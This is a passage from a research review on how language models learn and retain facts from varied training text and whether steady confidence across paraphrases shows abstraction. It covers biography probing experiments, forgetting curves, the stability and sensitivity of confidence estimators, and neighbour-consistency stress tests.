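The single fixed biography is an extreme case, since people's biographies on the web differ in order and wording. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this variation is why large models trained on the web can answer such questions. They also report similar results from follow-up work with models of up to 1 billion parameters and data on up to 20 million people, a small scale by current standards.

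### Where a model stores an attribute

To predict Anya's employer, a model can use anything that comes before it in the text. In the standard order, that includes her birth date, birth city, university and major. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 300 universities, those two attributes are enough to identify more than 99% of the people. A model could therefore learn that the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta. That association would give perfect predictions in training but would be useless for answering a question that contains only her name.

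Allen-Zhu and Li checked for this with probes. They froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier to its last-layer activations at six points in each biography, each just before an attribute. When the model was trained on one biography per person in the standard order, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time at earlier points and nearly 100% of the time at the word right before the employer. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate at the first point, before the text had given any attributes.

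In a second test, they gave the model only a person's name and tried to read the person's attributes from its activations. This probe's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. They infer that varied evidence pushes a model to attach each attribute to the name, so that it can recall the attribute when asked about that person, instead of spreading it over the rest of the biography.

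This mechanism explains why order matters so much. If the sentences come in many orders, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer. If they are reworded but kept in a fixed order, the model can still use the other attributes to predict the employer. The mechanism also explains why birth dates scored higher, since they came straight after the name in the standard order and the model had no other attribute to depend on.

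In another dataset, the sentences were shuffled, but three pairs always stayed in order, such as university before major. The probes read the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared. A probe shows where a classifier can read an attribute, but the model may get it from somewhere else when it answers. Still, this experiment and the question-answering results both fit the explanation.

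Attaching a fact to a name makes it independent of the sentences around it, but the stable abstraction that Mahaut and colleagues have in mind is also independent of the fact's own wording. Allen-Zhu and Li asked about each attribute with one question template, which they had also used in fine-tuning. A model could score 96.6% on that template and still give different answers when someone rewords the question.

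Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, on the same biographies. It answered well only about birth dates and majors, however varied the biographies were. They argue that such a model can predict a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, so it can do well in training without linking the city to the person. Some of the inconsistency that Elazar and colleagues found in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT may therefore come from this training method and may be absent from models that predict the next token.

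### The stages of learning a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies to track a model's knowledge throughout training. They define knowledge as what a model has stored about its training data, independent of how the data expressed it. This is close to what Mahaut and colleagues mean by robust learning.

They wrote 25 templates for each attribute and split them differently for each person, using 20 in training and keeping five for testing. They trained a 44-million-parameter model, assembling a new biography with shuffled sentences each time a person came up. They then measured how well the model predicted each person's attributes in the wordings kept for testing. This tests transfer between wordings more directly than question answering does, but it is fairly easy because the model had been trained on the same templates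 filled in for other people.

The baseline is the loss of an ideal model that has the frequency of each attribute but no information about individuals. If 100 majors are equally common, this model gives the right one a probability of 1/100, for a loss of ln(100), or about 4.6. A model can get below the baseline only if it has learned something about particular people.

Training went through three stages:

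1. The model quickly learned how common each attribute was and reached the baseline.
2. It stayed there for a long time, with almost no knowledge of individuals. The length of this plateau grew nearly in proportion to the number of people.
3. It began to link people to their attributes, and its loss on the unseen wordings fell below the baseline.

During the plateau, the model gave more and more attention to the tokens of the person's name when it predicted an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training new models with attention patterns taken from earlier ones. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. So the model apparently has to develop a way of using names before it can learn much about the people they refer to.

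They also varied the number of templates and switched the shuffling on and off. Shuffling was crucial, but the model also needed some variety of wording. This agrees with the results of Allen-Zhu and Li, who tested with questions rather than unseen wordings.

Varied training did not stop the model from making confident mistakes. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. A well-calibrated model's loss on these people would have stayed at the baseline, but this model's loss rose above it soon after the plateau, when the model began to learn about the people in its data. It gave high probability to wrong attributes, although it was less confident about unseen people than about people it had seen.

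This complicates the first step in Mahaut and colleagues' argument, that a model needs stable abstractions to minimize hallucination. The model began to hallucinate about unknown people at the same time as it learned facts it could use in new wordings. Good abstraction may reduce errors about facts in the training data but not about facts missing from it.

### Facts learned from a single wording

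Allen-Zhu and Li showed in two ways that a model can sometimes learn to use a fact that appears in only one wording in its training data.

First, they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for later. Each person had only one biography, in the standard order, yet the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. However, questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than in ordinary training data.

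Second, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. The original 100,000 people still had one biography each, with its sentences shuffled. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities only, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original group, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by Llama, accuracy on the original group rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

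The celebrities' biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the other group, for example when only one group had its sentences shuffled. Using text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help.

The single-biography group shows that a model doesn't need varied evidence about every fact. Varied evidence about some people seems to teach it to attach attributes to names, and it then does the same for people whose biographies it has seen in only one wording. So a model has not necessarily memorised a sentence just because its training data stated the fact in a single way. The number of phrasings of a fact in the data may also be a poor guide to how well a model has learned it.

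Some of the benefit may have come from repetition. The celebrities made up five sixths of the biographies the model read, so each appeared five times as often as anyone else. Zucchet and colleagues gave everyone equally varied biographies and found that showing some people more often still shortened the plateau. They suggest that a model can develop the attention patterns it needs more quickly on a small group it sees often, then use them for everyone. They offer this as a partial explanation of the celebrity result, and think the effect may have been larger there because the other people had only one biography each.

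### Duplicates and paraphrases in ordinary training

The models in these experiments read almost nothing but biographies, whereas OLMo, in Chang and colleagues' experiment, met invented facts in the course of its ordinary training. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional subjects such as a government of Mars, and divided the passages into three groups of 40:

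- Duplicates: the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, always in the same words.
- Paraphrases: the model saw each passage ten times at the same intervals, with different wording each time.
- Once: the model saw each passage a single time.

For each passage they wrote 15 test sentences, or 1,800 in total. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine several sentences. Each ended in a short target phrase. In one passage, Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". In the paraphrase, it "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership". The target in both is "Zorgon's leadership".

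They defined two measures based on ℓ, the log-probability of the target phrase. Effectivity is the immediate gain from one exposure:

effectivity = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

The peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the exposure. The measurement uses a peak because the training algorithm spreads the effect of each batch over several updates.

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

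retainability(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

For example, the log-probability might rise from −8 before the first exposure to −5 at the last peak, a gain of 3. If it drops to −6.5 after another 500 steps, half the gain remains, so retainability is 0.5.

Duplicates raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did on all three kinds of test sentence, even the reworded ones. Chang and colleagues found this counterintuitive because removing duplicates from training data usually improves models. The advantage faded once the exposures stopped, and the two groups were at a similar level by the end of the measurements.

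The gains on original sentences and on their paraphrases differed clearly in the group with duplicates but were almost equal in the group with paraphrased passages.

Of all the training experiments, this comes closest to testing whether varied evidence leads to equal confidence across phrasings. It compares the probability of one claim in two wordings, and the researchers controlled which wordings the model had seen. Using the same target phrase in both sentences avoids some of the problems that rare phrasings cause when comparing sequence probabilities. The result supports Mahaut and colleagues' view that a model trained on varied evidence will treat equivalent phrasings more equally.

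But the gap closed only because the original sentence gained less. The ten exposures in the paraphrase group were probably the original passage and nine rewordings, so the model would have seen the exact test sentence about once instead of ten times. In the short term, duplicated passages produced larger gains on the reworded sentences than paraphrased passages did, and still larger gains on the original sentences.

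The model learned the duplicated facts less well by the test of equal confidence, but at first it had learned more about reworded sentences stating those facts. Unequal confidence may therefore mean that a model knows a fact in several wordings and is especially familiar with one of them.

Each group used different passages, so some of the difference may come from the passages themselves. Chang and colleagues also measured only probabilities and did not check what the model would write if asked about these facts.

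### How quickly models forget

Retainability fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps since the last peak was multiplied by a given factor:

drop in retainability = a × log(t₂ / t₁)

A larger decay constant, a, means faster forgetting. With base-10 logarithms, which fit Chang and colleagues' estimates of when a gain runs out, a constant of 0.25 means the model loses 25% of its original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 25% between steps 100 and 1,000.

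They conclude that models tend to forget duplicates faster than paraphrases, and suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates improves training. In their main runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, this was true for the exact sentences at every stage of training. The results were mixed for reworded sentences, which matter more for abstraction.

| Model and training set-up | Stage of training | Decay constant, duplicates | Decay constant, paraphrases |
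|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, normal | Early | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 7B, normal | Middle | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 7B, normal | Late | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1B, normal | Middle | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1B, normal | Late | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 7B, small batches | Early | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 7B, small batches | Middle | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 7B, small batches | Late | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 7B, small batches, constant learning rate | Early | 0.28 | 0.30 |
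| 7B, small batches, constant learning rate | Middle | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 7B, small batches, constant learning rate | Late | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly in three of the eleven comparisons and faster in seven, with one tie. The small-batch runs deserve less weight because they used a sixteenth of OLMo's normal batch size. Without them, paraphrases had an advantage in only three of five comparisons, and one of those differences was 0.01. So there isn't much evidence that varied wording protects a fact from being forgotten.

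How often a fact appears also matters. Extending the forgetting curve for duplicated passages suggests that the middle-stage 7B model would lose all its gains on reworded sentences after about 95 billion tokens, or only about 3 billion with small batches. Chang and colleagues argue that a fact that appears at longer intervals than this can never become probable enough for a model to produce it, however long training lasts. They call the longest workable interval the learnability threshold and expect it to vary between facts. A rare fact could therefore go unlearned even if every mention of it uses new wording.

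The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but a model late in training gained no more from each exposure than it had earlier. Larger models may therefore need fewer exposures, though two sizes are too few to show how far this trend continues.

Forgetting was much faster when training switched completely to new facts. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on biographies of new people, and its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The model had learned the original facts from highly varied biographies, so variety did not protect them. Mixing some of the old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

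The model's attention patterns barely changed during this collapse. A much simpler network without attention forgot in a similar way when the researchers trained it to match random keys to values. They conclude that training on new people mainly disrupts the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store associations between names and attributes. On this account, a model can keep the general ability to look up a person by name and still lose the facts about that person.

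Fine-tuning worked better on people the model already partly knew. Accuracy on a group that appeared less often in training rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse.

### How many paraphrases a model needs

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, tried to add new facts to larger models that had already finished training. One of their datasets describes 23 fictional companies and has 690 questions about them. They used a language model to split each document into separate facts, name the company or product in every fact, and write five paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned the larger models on prompts such as "Tell me a fact about [company]", with each paraphrase as a reply.

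To see how much the paraphrases contributed, they started with only the original statement of each fact and added paraphrases until there were five. Accuracy rose with each addition but began to level off at about three paraphrases. This suggests that a model needs only a few wordings of a fact to use it.

However, that result comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one dataset. Each extra paraphrase also enlarged the training set, so some of the gain may have come from more exposures rather than more variety. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments are better evidence on that point because they used a fixed training length.

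Ovadia and colleagues' main comparison also shows that paraphrasing alone may achieve very little. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions about the fictional companies.

| Training text | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| 100 rewordings of each document | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Separate facts with paraphrases, as prompts and replies | 81.8% | 86.2% |

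One hundred rewordings worked less well than five, which suggests that variety of wording isn't enough. Rewording also did little on the other datasets. For rarely viewed Wikipedia topics, it raised Llama's accuracy from 40.5% to 49.2%, while separate facts raised it to 76.8%. On questions that required combining several news articles, Llama scored 41.2% with rewordings, slightly below its 45.0% with the original documents.

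One possible explanation follows from Allen-Zhu and Li's mechanism. A reworded document may keep its facts in much the same order, so a model can still predict each fact from the ones before it. Stating each fact separately, with the company's name, removes that shortcut. Extra wordings can also help by stating a fact in both directions, since models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", as Ovadia and colleagues note.

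The format of the training text may matter just as much. Prompts and replies resemble the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could answer questions about people with a single biography when its original training included questions about other people. Ovadia and colleagues' main comparison changed the format, the separation of facts and the number of wordings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

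## The case that equal confidence does not show a fact was learned

Chang and colleagues found that varied training text led a model to treat two wordings of a fact more equally. The reverse inference, from equal treatment to a learned fact, is weaker. A model may give every wording the same score because the fact was absent from its training data, or because it is equally confident in a false claim however it is worded. A confidence estimator may also give similar scores to all wordings regardless of what the model has learned.

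### Four combinations of knowledge and scores

The table shows scores that an estimator might give to four phrasings of one true statement, with their standard deviation (SD).

| | Equal scores | Unequal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fact learned | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 (SD 0.01): the model recognises the fact in every wording | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.40 (SD 0.24): the model misreads one idiom, or the estimator reacts to it |
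| Fact not learned | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 (SD 0.00): the model has never met the fact | 0.95, 0.35, 0.45, 0.30 (SD 0.26): the model has memorised one sentence |

If we take equal scores as a sign of abstraction and unequal scores as a sign of reliance on wording, we will classify the top left and bottom right cells correctly and the other two incorrectly. We can't use the size of the spread to correct these errors, because the scores that vary least in the table are for a fact the model was never trained on, and the two unequal sets have almost the same SD.

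A model should be equally confident in every paraphrase of a fact, even a fact it has never learned. A model that assigns 0.50 to every paraphrase meets this norm, but its consistency is not evidence that it knows the fact.

A model can also be equally confident in every wording of a false claim. If its training data often repeats, in many wordings, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model might give 0.95 confidence to every phrasing of that claim. Models do make self-consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer each time someone asks. So equal confidence can at most show that a model has abstracted a claim from its wordings, not that the claim is true.

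### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

One way to tell a steady 0.95 from a steady 0.50 is to change the meaning and see whether the score moves. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned this idea into a measure. They treat an estimator as a function f(y, x, t) that takes an answer y, a question x and an instruction t, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and returns a score from 0 to 1. They then define three properties, using a small tolerance ε:

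- Robustness: rewording the instruction changes the score of the same answer by at most ε.
- Stability: two answers with the same meaning get scores within ε of each other.
- Sensitivity: two answers with different meanings get scores more than ε apart.

To measure stability and sensitivity, they sample ten answers to a question and have GPT-4o sort them into groups by meaning. They use the largest and the smallest group:

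stability = 1 − average over questions of SD(scores in the largest group)

sensitivity = average over questions of |Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|

Here Δ(A, B) is the average absolute difference between the scores of an answer in A and an answer in B. Subtracting Δ(largest, largest) removes the differences due to wording alone.

For example, an estimator might give 0.90 to "Paris", 0.80 to "It's Paris", 0.85 to "Paris, France" and 0.30 to "Lyon". The three Paris answers have a standard deviation of 0.04, so stability is 0.96. They differ from the Lyon answer by 0.55 on average and from one another by 0.04 (counting each answer's comparison with itself), so sensitivity is 0.51. If the estimator had given 0.85 to all four answers, stability would rise to 1.00 and sensitivity would fall to 0.

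Robustness has the same form as stability, but the scores come from ten different instructions:

robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(scores under the different instructions)

Xia and colleagues include only the instructions that led to an answer with the same meaning as the default one. These made up 64% of the instructions on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They never reword the question, so high robustness is not evidence that an estimator would treat paraphrased questions alike. Stability, which compares different wordings of one claim, is closer to Mahaut and colleagues' test.

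These are averages, so they can hide bad cases. An estimator that keeps all equivalent answers within 0.10 of each other must have a stability of at least 0.95, but so does an estimator with an SD of 0 on nine questions and 0.50 on the tenth.

### An estimator that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show how well an estimator can do without using the answer. They created 100,000 questions, gave each a difficulty d drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and simulated ten answers per question, each with a 1 − d probability of being right. They compared four estimators.

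| Score given to each answer | Calibration error | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − d, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with probability 1 − d of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The estimator in the second row is well calibrated, separates right from wrong answers fairly well and is perfectly stable, but it can't help someone decide whether to believe a particular answer. On a question with a difficulty of 0.1, about nine in ten answers are right, and the estimator gives all ten a score of 0.9. Its AUROC is high because most right answers come from easy questions, which get high scores.

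The estimator that always gives 0.5 fails on AUROC, so a check of discrimination will catch it. The estimator that depends only on difficulty passes that check, and only sensitivity, of the measures in the table, shows that this estimator ignores the answer.

### Ten estimators on real questions

In their main experiment, Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators on ten models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o, but could run only five of the estimators on it. They used 1,000 test questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives each estimator's lowest and highest result across the four datasets, averaged over models.

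| Estimator | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the answer | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Sequence probability, rescaled to fit correctness | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Boosted probability (a variant of sequence probability) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 |
| P(True) prompt | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
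| Separate classifier given the question and answer as text | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Statistic computed from attention | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Statistic computed from activations | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Trained probe at the end of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Trained probe at the end of the question, for P(I know) | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

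Almost every estimator was robust and stable, and none was very sensitive. The three most sensitive estimators were also the least stable. Larger models did slightly better on all three measures, but the trend varied between estimators. Models trained to reason before answering gave similar results to the others.

The sensitivity figures look worse than they are, because even a perfect estimator would not reach 1.00 on real questions. If a model names two wrong cities, both answers should get low scores, so the difference between those scores should be about 0. The simulation avoids this problem by treating all wrong answers to a question as having the same meaning.

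Xia and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they separate the cases in which one answer was right and the other wrong. A perfect estimator would have a sensitivity of 1 in those cases and 0 when both answers were right or both were wrong. The P(True) prompt scored 0.35 in the first kind of case and 0.23 in the second, and the probe at the end of the answer scored 0.27 and 0.17. For every other estimator, the two scores differed by at most 0.02. Pairs of wrong answers therefore don't explain the low scores, and much of the best estimators' sensitivity was to something other than correctness.

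The groupings seem sound. Two people checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgments, and one approved 97.5% of the groupings and the other 96.5%. Sensitivity also barely changed when the researchers compared the largest group with all the other answers instead of only the smallest group.

A model may state equal confidence across paraphrases because it tends to write high numbers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small set of components inside each model drives inflated stated confidence across datasets, and that these components respond to the answer largely regardless of whether it is right. A model that writes "95%" after nearly every answer will state the same confidence for almost every phrasing of a fact, even if the fact was not in its training data.

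### A stable and sensitive estimator can be wrong

Sensitivity doesn't show that a score moves in the right direction, because the formula uses absolute differences. For example, Xia and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The right answer is a concave lens, and the model's sampled answers were "Convex", "Concave lens" and "Concave".

| Estimator | "Convex" (wrong) | "Concave lens" | "Concave" | Stability | Sensitivity |
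|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe at the end of the question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained probe at the end of the answer | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| P(True) prompt | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Stated confidence was perfectly stable and perfectly sensitive here, but it was higher for false statements than for true ones. Stability and sensitivity can both be measured without knowing the right answer, so neither can reveal this error.

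The probe at the end of the answer gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave". Xia and colleagues suspect the scores differ because the probe uses only the activations at the last token, and the two answers end in different words. If so, the example belongs in the top right cell of the first table, where the scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Mahaut and colleagues based their P(True) probe on the same earlier design but used activations from another layer.

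### Steadiness from squeezing the scores

An estimator can become more consistent without any change in the model or in how well the estimator separates right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues' results show this for sequence probability before and after Platt scaling, which passes the probability through an S-shaped curve fitted to past right and wrong answers. The curve keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC was identical for both estimators on all four datasets.

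Rescaling nevertheless raised average stability from 0.93 to about 0.985, because it squeezed the scores together. The average SD across equivalent answers fell from 0.07 to about 0.015, and sensitivity fell from 0.18 to 0.04. Both fell to about a fifth of their earlier values, so the ratio of variation due to wording to variation due to meaning barely changed.

Across all models and estimators, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Squeezing scores into a narrow range probably accounts for part of this. An estimator with scores between 0.45 and 0.55 can't have an SD above 0.05 on any question, and it can't be very sensitive either.

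An SD across paraphrases is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the same scores move when the meaning changes. An SD of 0.05 is small if false versions of the statement score 0.80 lower, and large if they score 0.03 lower. Comparing SDs between models also requires caution, because Mahaut and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and one model could look steadier than another because its probe gave less extreme scores.

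### Why P(I know) is always stable and never sensitive

The probe for P(I know) had a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.00 on every dataset, and this follows from its design. It takes the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written an answer. Its score is therefore a function of the question and instruction alone:

f(y, x, t) = g(x, t)

All ten sampled answers to a question get the same score, so their SD is 0 and stability is 1. The difference between any two scores is also 0, so sensitivity is 0. A model would get these values whether it knew everything or nothing.

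This should not count as a defect of P(I know), which is a forecast made before there is an answer to judge. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence that depends only on the question from confidence that also depends on the reasoning and the answer, and argues that the two need different training targets. If a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, the ideal score before it answers is 0.6. After it answers, the ideal score is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

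A fair test of sensitivity for P(I know) would instead change the question, for instance by replacing a well-known person with an obscure one, and check that the score falls when the model no longer knows the answer. A model could pass even this test for the wrong reasons, because a question contains many clues to whether the model will get it right.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes some of these clues. If a model gets many history questions wrong, a predictor may learn to give all history questions a low score. It would then give a question about Abraham Lincoln a low score even if the model knows the answer. A predictor may also learn to give every question with two options a high score, because these are easier to guess correctly.

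*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that simple probes could use a model's activations before it answered to predict how difficult people find a problem and how often the model would solve it. Difficulty for people was easier to predict. A question-only score may therefore partly reflect how hard a question is in general.

Rewording a question seldom changes its subject, format or difficulty. "In what city was Louis Renault born?" and "What is Louis Renault's city of birth?" are both biographical and equally hard. A confidence score that reflects only such properties will be the same for both, so the fact will pass a paraphrase test whether or not the model knows where Renault was born.

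When Xia and colleagues ranked the ten estimators on each measure and averaged the ranks, the P(I know) probe came first, even though its sensitivity was zero, meaning it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Its calibration and perfect stability made up for this in the average.

### Steady answers under pressure

Consistent answers to a repeated question can also give a false impression that a model has learned a fact well. *Illusions of Confidence?* reports a pilot study of 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the researchers showed the model the same plausible wrong answer from several other supposed AI systems, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

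The researchers argue that a model holds a fact robustly only if it also knows related facts. In one of their examples, a model consistently gave the correct answer, Belfast, when asked which city in Waldo County, Maine, a railway started from. But when they asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered "No". After they told it that, according to verified records, Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer about the railway to Burnham Junction.

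To measure this kind of support, they collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each. These cover attributes of the correct answer, things that follow from it, and facts that distinguish it from similar entities. The neighbour-consistency score of a fact is

score = p(target) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m)

where p(target) is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, always answers six of eight neighbouring questions correctly, and gets the other two right half the time. Its score is 1 × (0.25)^(1/8), or 0.84. If it never answers one of the eight correctly, the score is 0 however well it does on the rest.

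They then looked only at facts a model had answered correctly in every sample, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In the main tests, the misleading context came from a single peer or source. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy.

| Model | Peer: high-scoring facts | Peer: low-scoring facts | Source: high-scoring facts | Source: low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
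| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

In every comparison, the model retained a fact better when it had also learned the neighbouring facts. Self-consistency could not have predicted this difference, because it was perfect or almost perfect for all of these facts. The difference showed no clear trend with size in tests of Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

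Accuracy fell much further in the pilot, to 33.8%, than in any of the main tests of the same model. When all the simulated peers gave the wrong answer in the main tests, Qwen3's accuracy was still 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones. Differences in the questions and prompts may explain some of the gap, and the main tests also excluded refusals from the accuracy figures. The pilot shows that steady answers can change under pressure, but 33.8% is not a good estimate of how often they do.

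### What the stress tests leave open

These experiments repeated the same question to find steady answers, then added misleading context. They didn't test whether a model treats equivalent phrasings alike. A model might pass every paraphrase test and still adopt a wrong answer from its peers, or it might keep its answer despite its peers but do worse when the question is worded unusually.

Changing its answer when misled also doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. A person who is fairly sure of an obscure date might defer to five colleagues who all give another one. Models trained to follow instructions may be even more inclined to use the information in their prompt. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to reconsider its answer, the drop for low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, so in many cases the model could still produce the right answer after being misled.

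Another explanation for the gap is that the high-scoring facts are better known. In an appendix, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rate the popularity of each fact from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones, which were also rated more difficult. A popular fact probably appears more often in training data, as do the facts around it. Frequent exposure could therefore make a model both more resistant to pressure and better at the neighbouring questions, even if knowing the neighbouring facts didn't contribute to that resistance. The appendix doesn't compare high- and low-scoring facts of equal popularity, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

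Popularity also weakens the theory behind the score. The researchers derive it from Bayes' rule, as evidence about whether a model has a "structured" belief or has memorised an isolated fact:

odds of structured belief = prior odds × P(neighbours correct | structured) / P(neighbours correct | isolated)

Tests that use neighbouring questions rely on the assumption that a model with only an isolated fact will answer them badly. Suppose a model with a structured belief answers each of eight neighbouring questions correctly with probability 0.9, and a model with an isolated fact does so with probability 0.5. Eight correct answers then multiply the odds that the belief is structured by about 110. But a model may have separately memorised many facts about a famous person. If that raises the second probability to 0.85, the same eight answers multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

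The neighbour-consistency score is open to the same objection as equal confidence. A model can be consistent across neighbouring facts because it has memorised each of the eight, just as it can be consistent across eight phrasings it has memorised. The study's main evidence for the score is that it predicts resistance to misleading context in all four models. The researchers also use the idea to train models.

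### Exposing failures and certifying success

One could reply that Mahaut and colleagues proposed the test to expose poorly learned facts, not to certify well-learned ones. A model that gives 0.50 to every phrasing of a fact it doesn't know doesn't contradict the claim that unequal confidence is a sign of poor learning.

The reply is a sound defence of the argument, but Mahaut and colleagues go beyond this limited use. They read steady scores as "indicating a stable encoding" and describe consistency tests as key to distinguishing facts a model has abstracted from statements it has memorised. To make that distinction, the test must show abstraction when scores are steady as well as memorisation when they vary.

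The objection about insensitive estimators is much weaker against their probe than against stated confidence or P(I know). The probe separated true statements from false ones well, and each false statement differed from a true one only in its object, so the probe must have responded to that change in many cases.

But a probe could separate most true statements from false ones and still give 0.50 to every phrasing of the facts the model doesn't know. The scores for these facts would be among the steadiest in the data, so the facts would fall with the well-learned ones in Mahaut and colleagues' histogram of standard deviations.

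Adding a check for sensitivity would make a pass stronger evidence that the model had abstracted a fact. In the earlier example, the model had abstracted 50 of 100 facts, and 70 passed, including all 50 of those, so a fact that passed had a 71% chance of being abstracted. Suppose the model had never encountered 15 of the 20 facts that passed wrongly, and their scores hardly changed when a wrong object replaced the correct one. Removing those 15 would leave 55 facts, of which the model had abstracted 50, or 91%. The model might have memorised the other five in every phrasing tested, which the check can't detect.

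Mahaut and colleagues' dataset pairs each true statement with a false one, so this check would require no new data collection. For each fact, one could compare the spread in confidence across paraphrases with the gap in confidence between the true and false versions. A fact would pass if its true phrasings scored near 0.95 and its false ones near 0.10. It would fail if both scored 0.50, despite the perfect consistency, or if the true version scored 0.10 and the false one 0.95.

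## Whether the variation lies in the model's knowledge or in the measurement

A sensitivity check can expose an estimator that ignores meaning, but it doesn't show why an estimator that responds to meaning would score the same fact 0.95 in one phrasing and 0.40 in another. The model's confidence may depend on the wording, or the estimator may react to the wording while the model's confidence stays the same. The two sentences may also not mean quite the same thing, in which case the scores should differ.

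### A variance decomposition

We can write the score for one phrasing of a fact as a sum:

score = c + k + m + e

Here c is the model's average confidence in the fact, k is how far the wording alone shifts that confidence, m is how far a difference in meaning shifts it, and e is the estimator's error. If the three shifts are independent of one another, their variances add up:

variance across phrasings = Var(k) + Var(m) + Var(e)

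Only Var(k), the variance in the model's knowledge, counts against the model. If a fact's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that comes from the model's knowledge and how much from the measurement.

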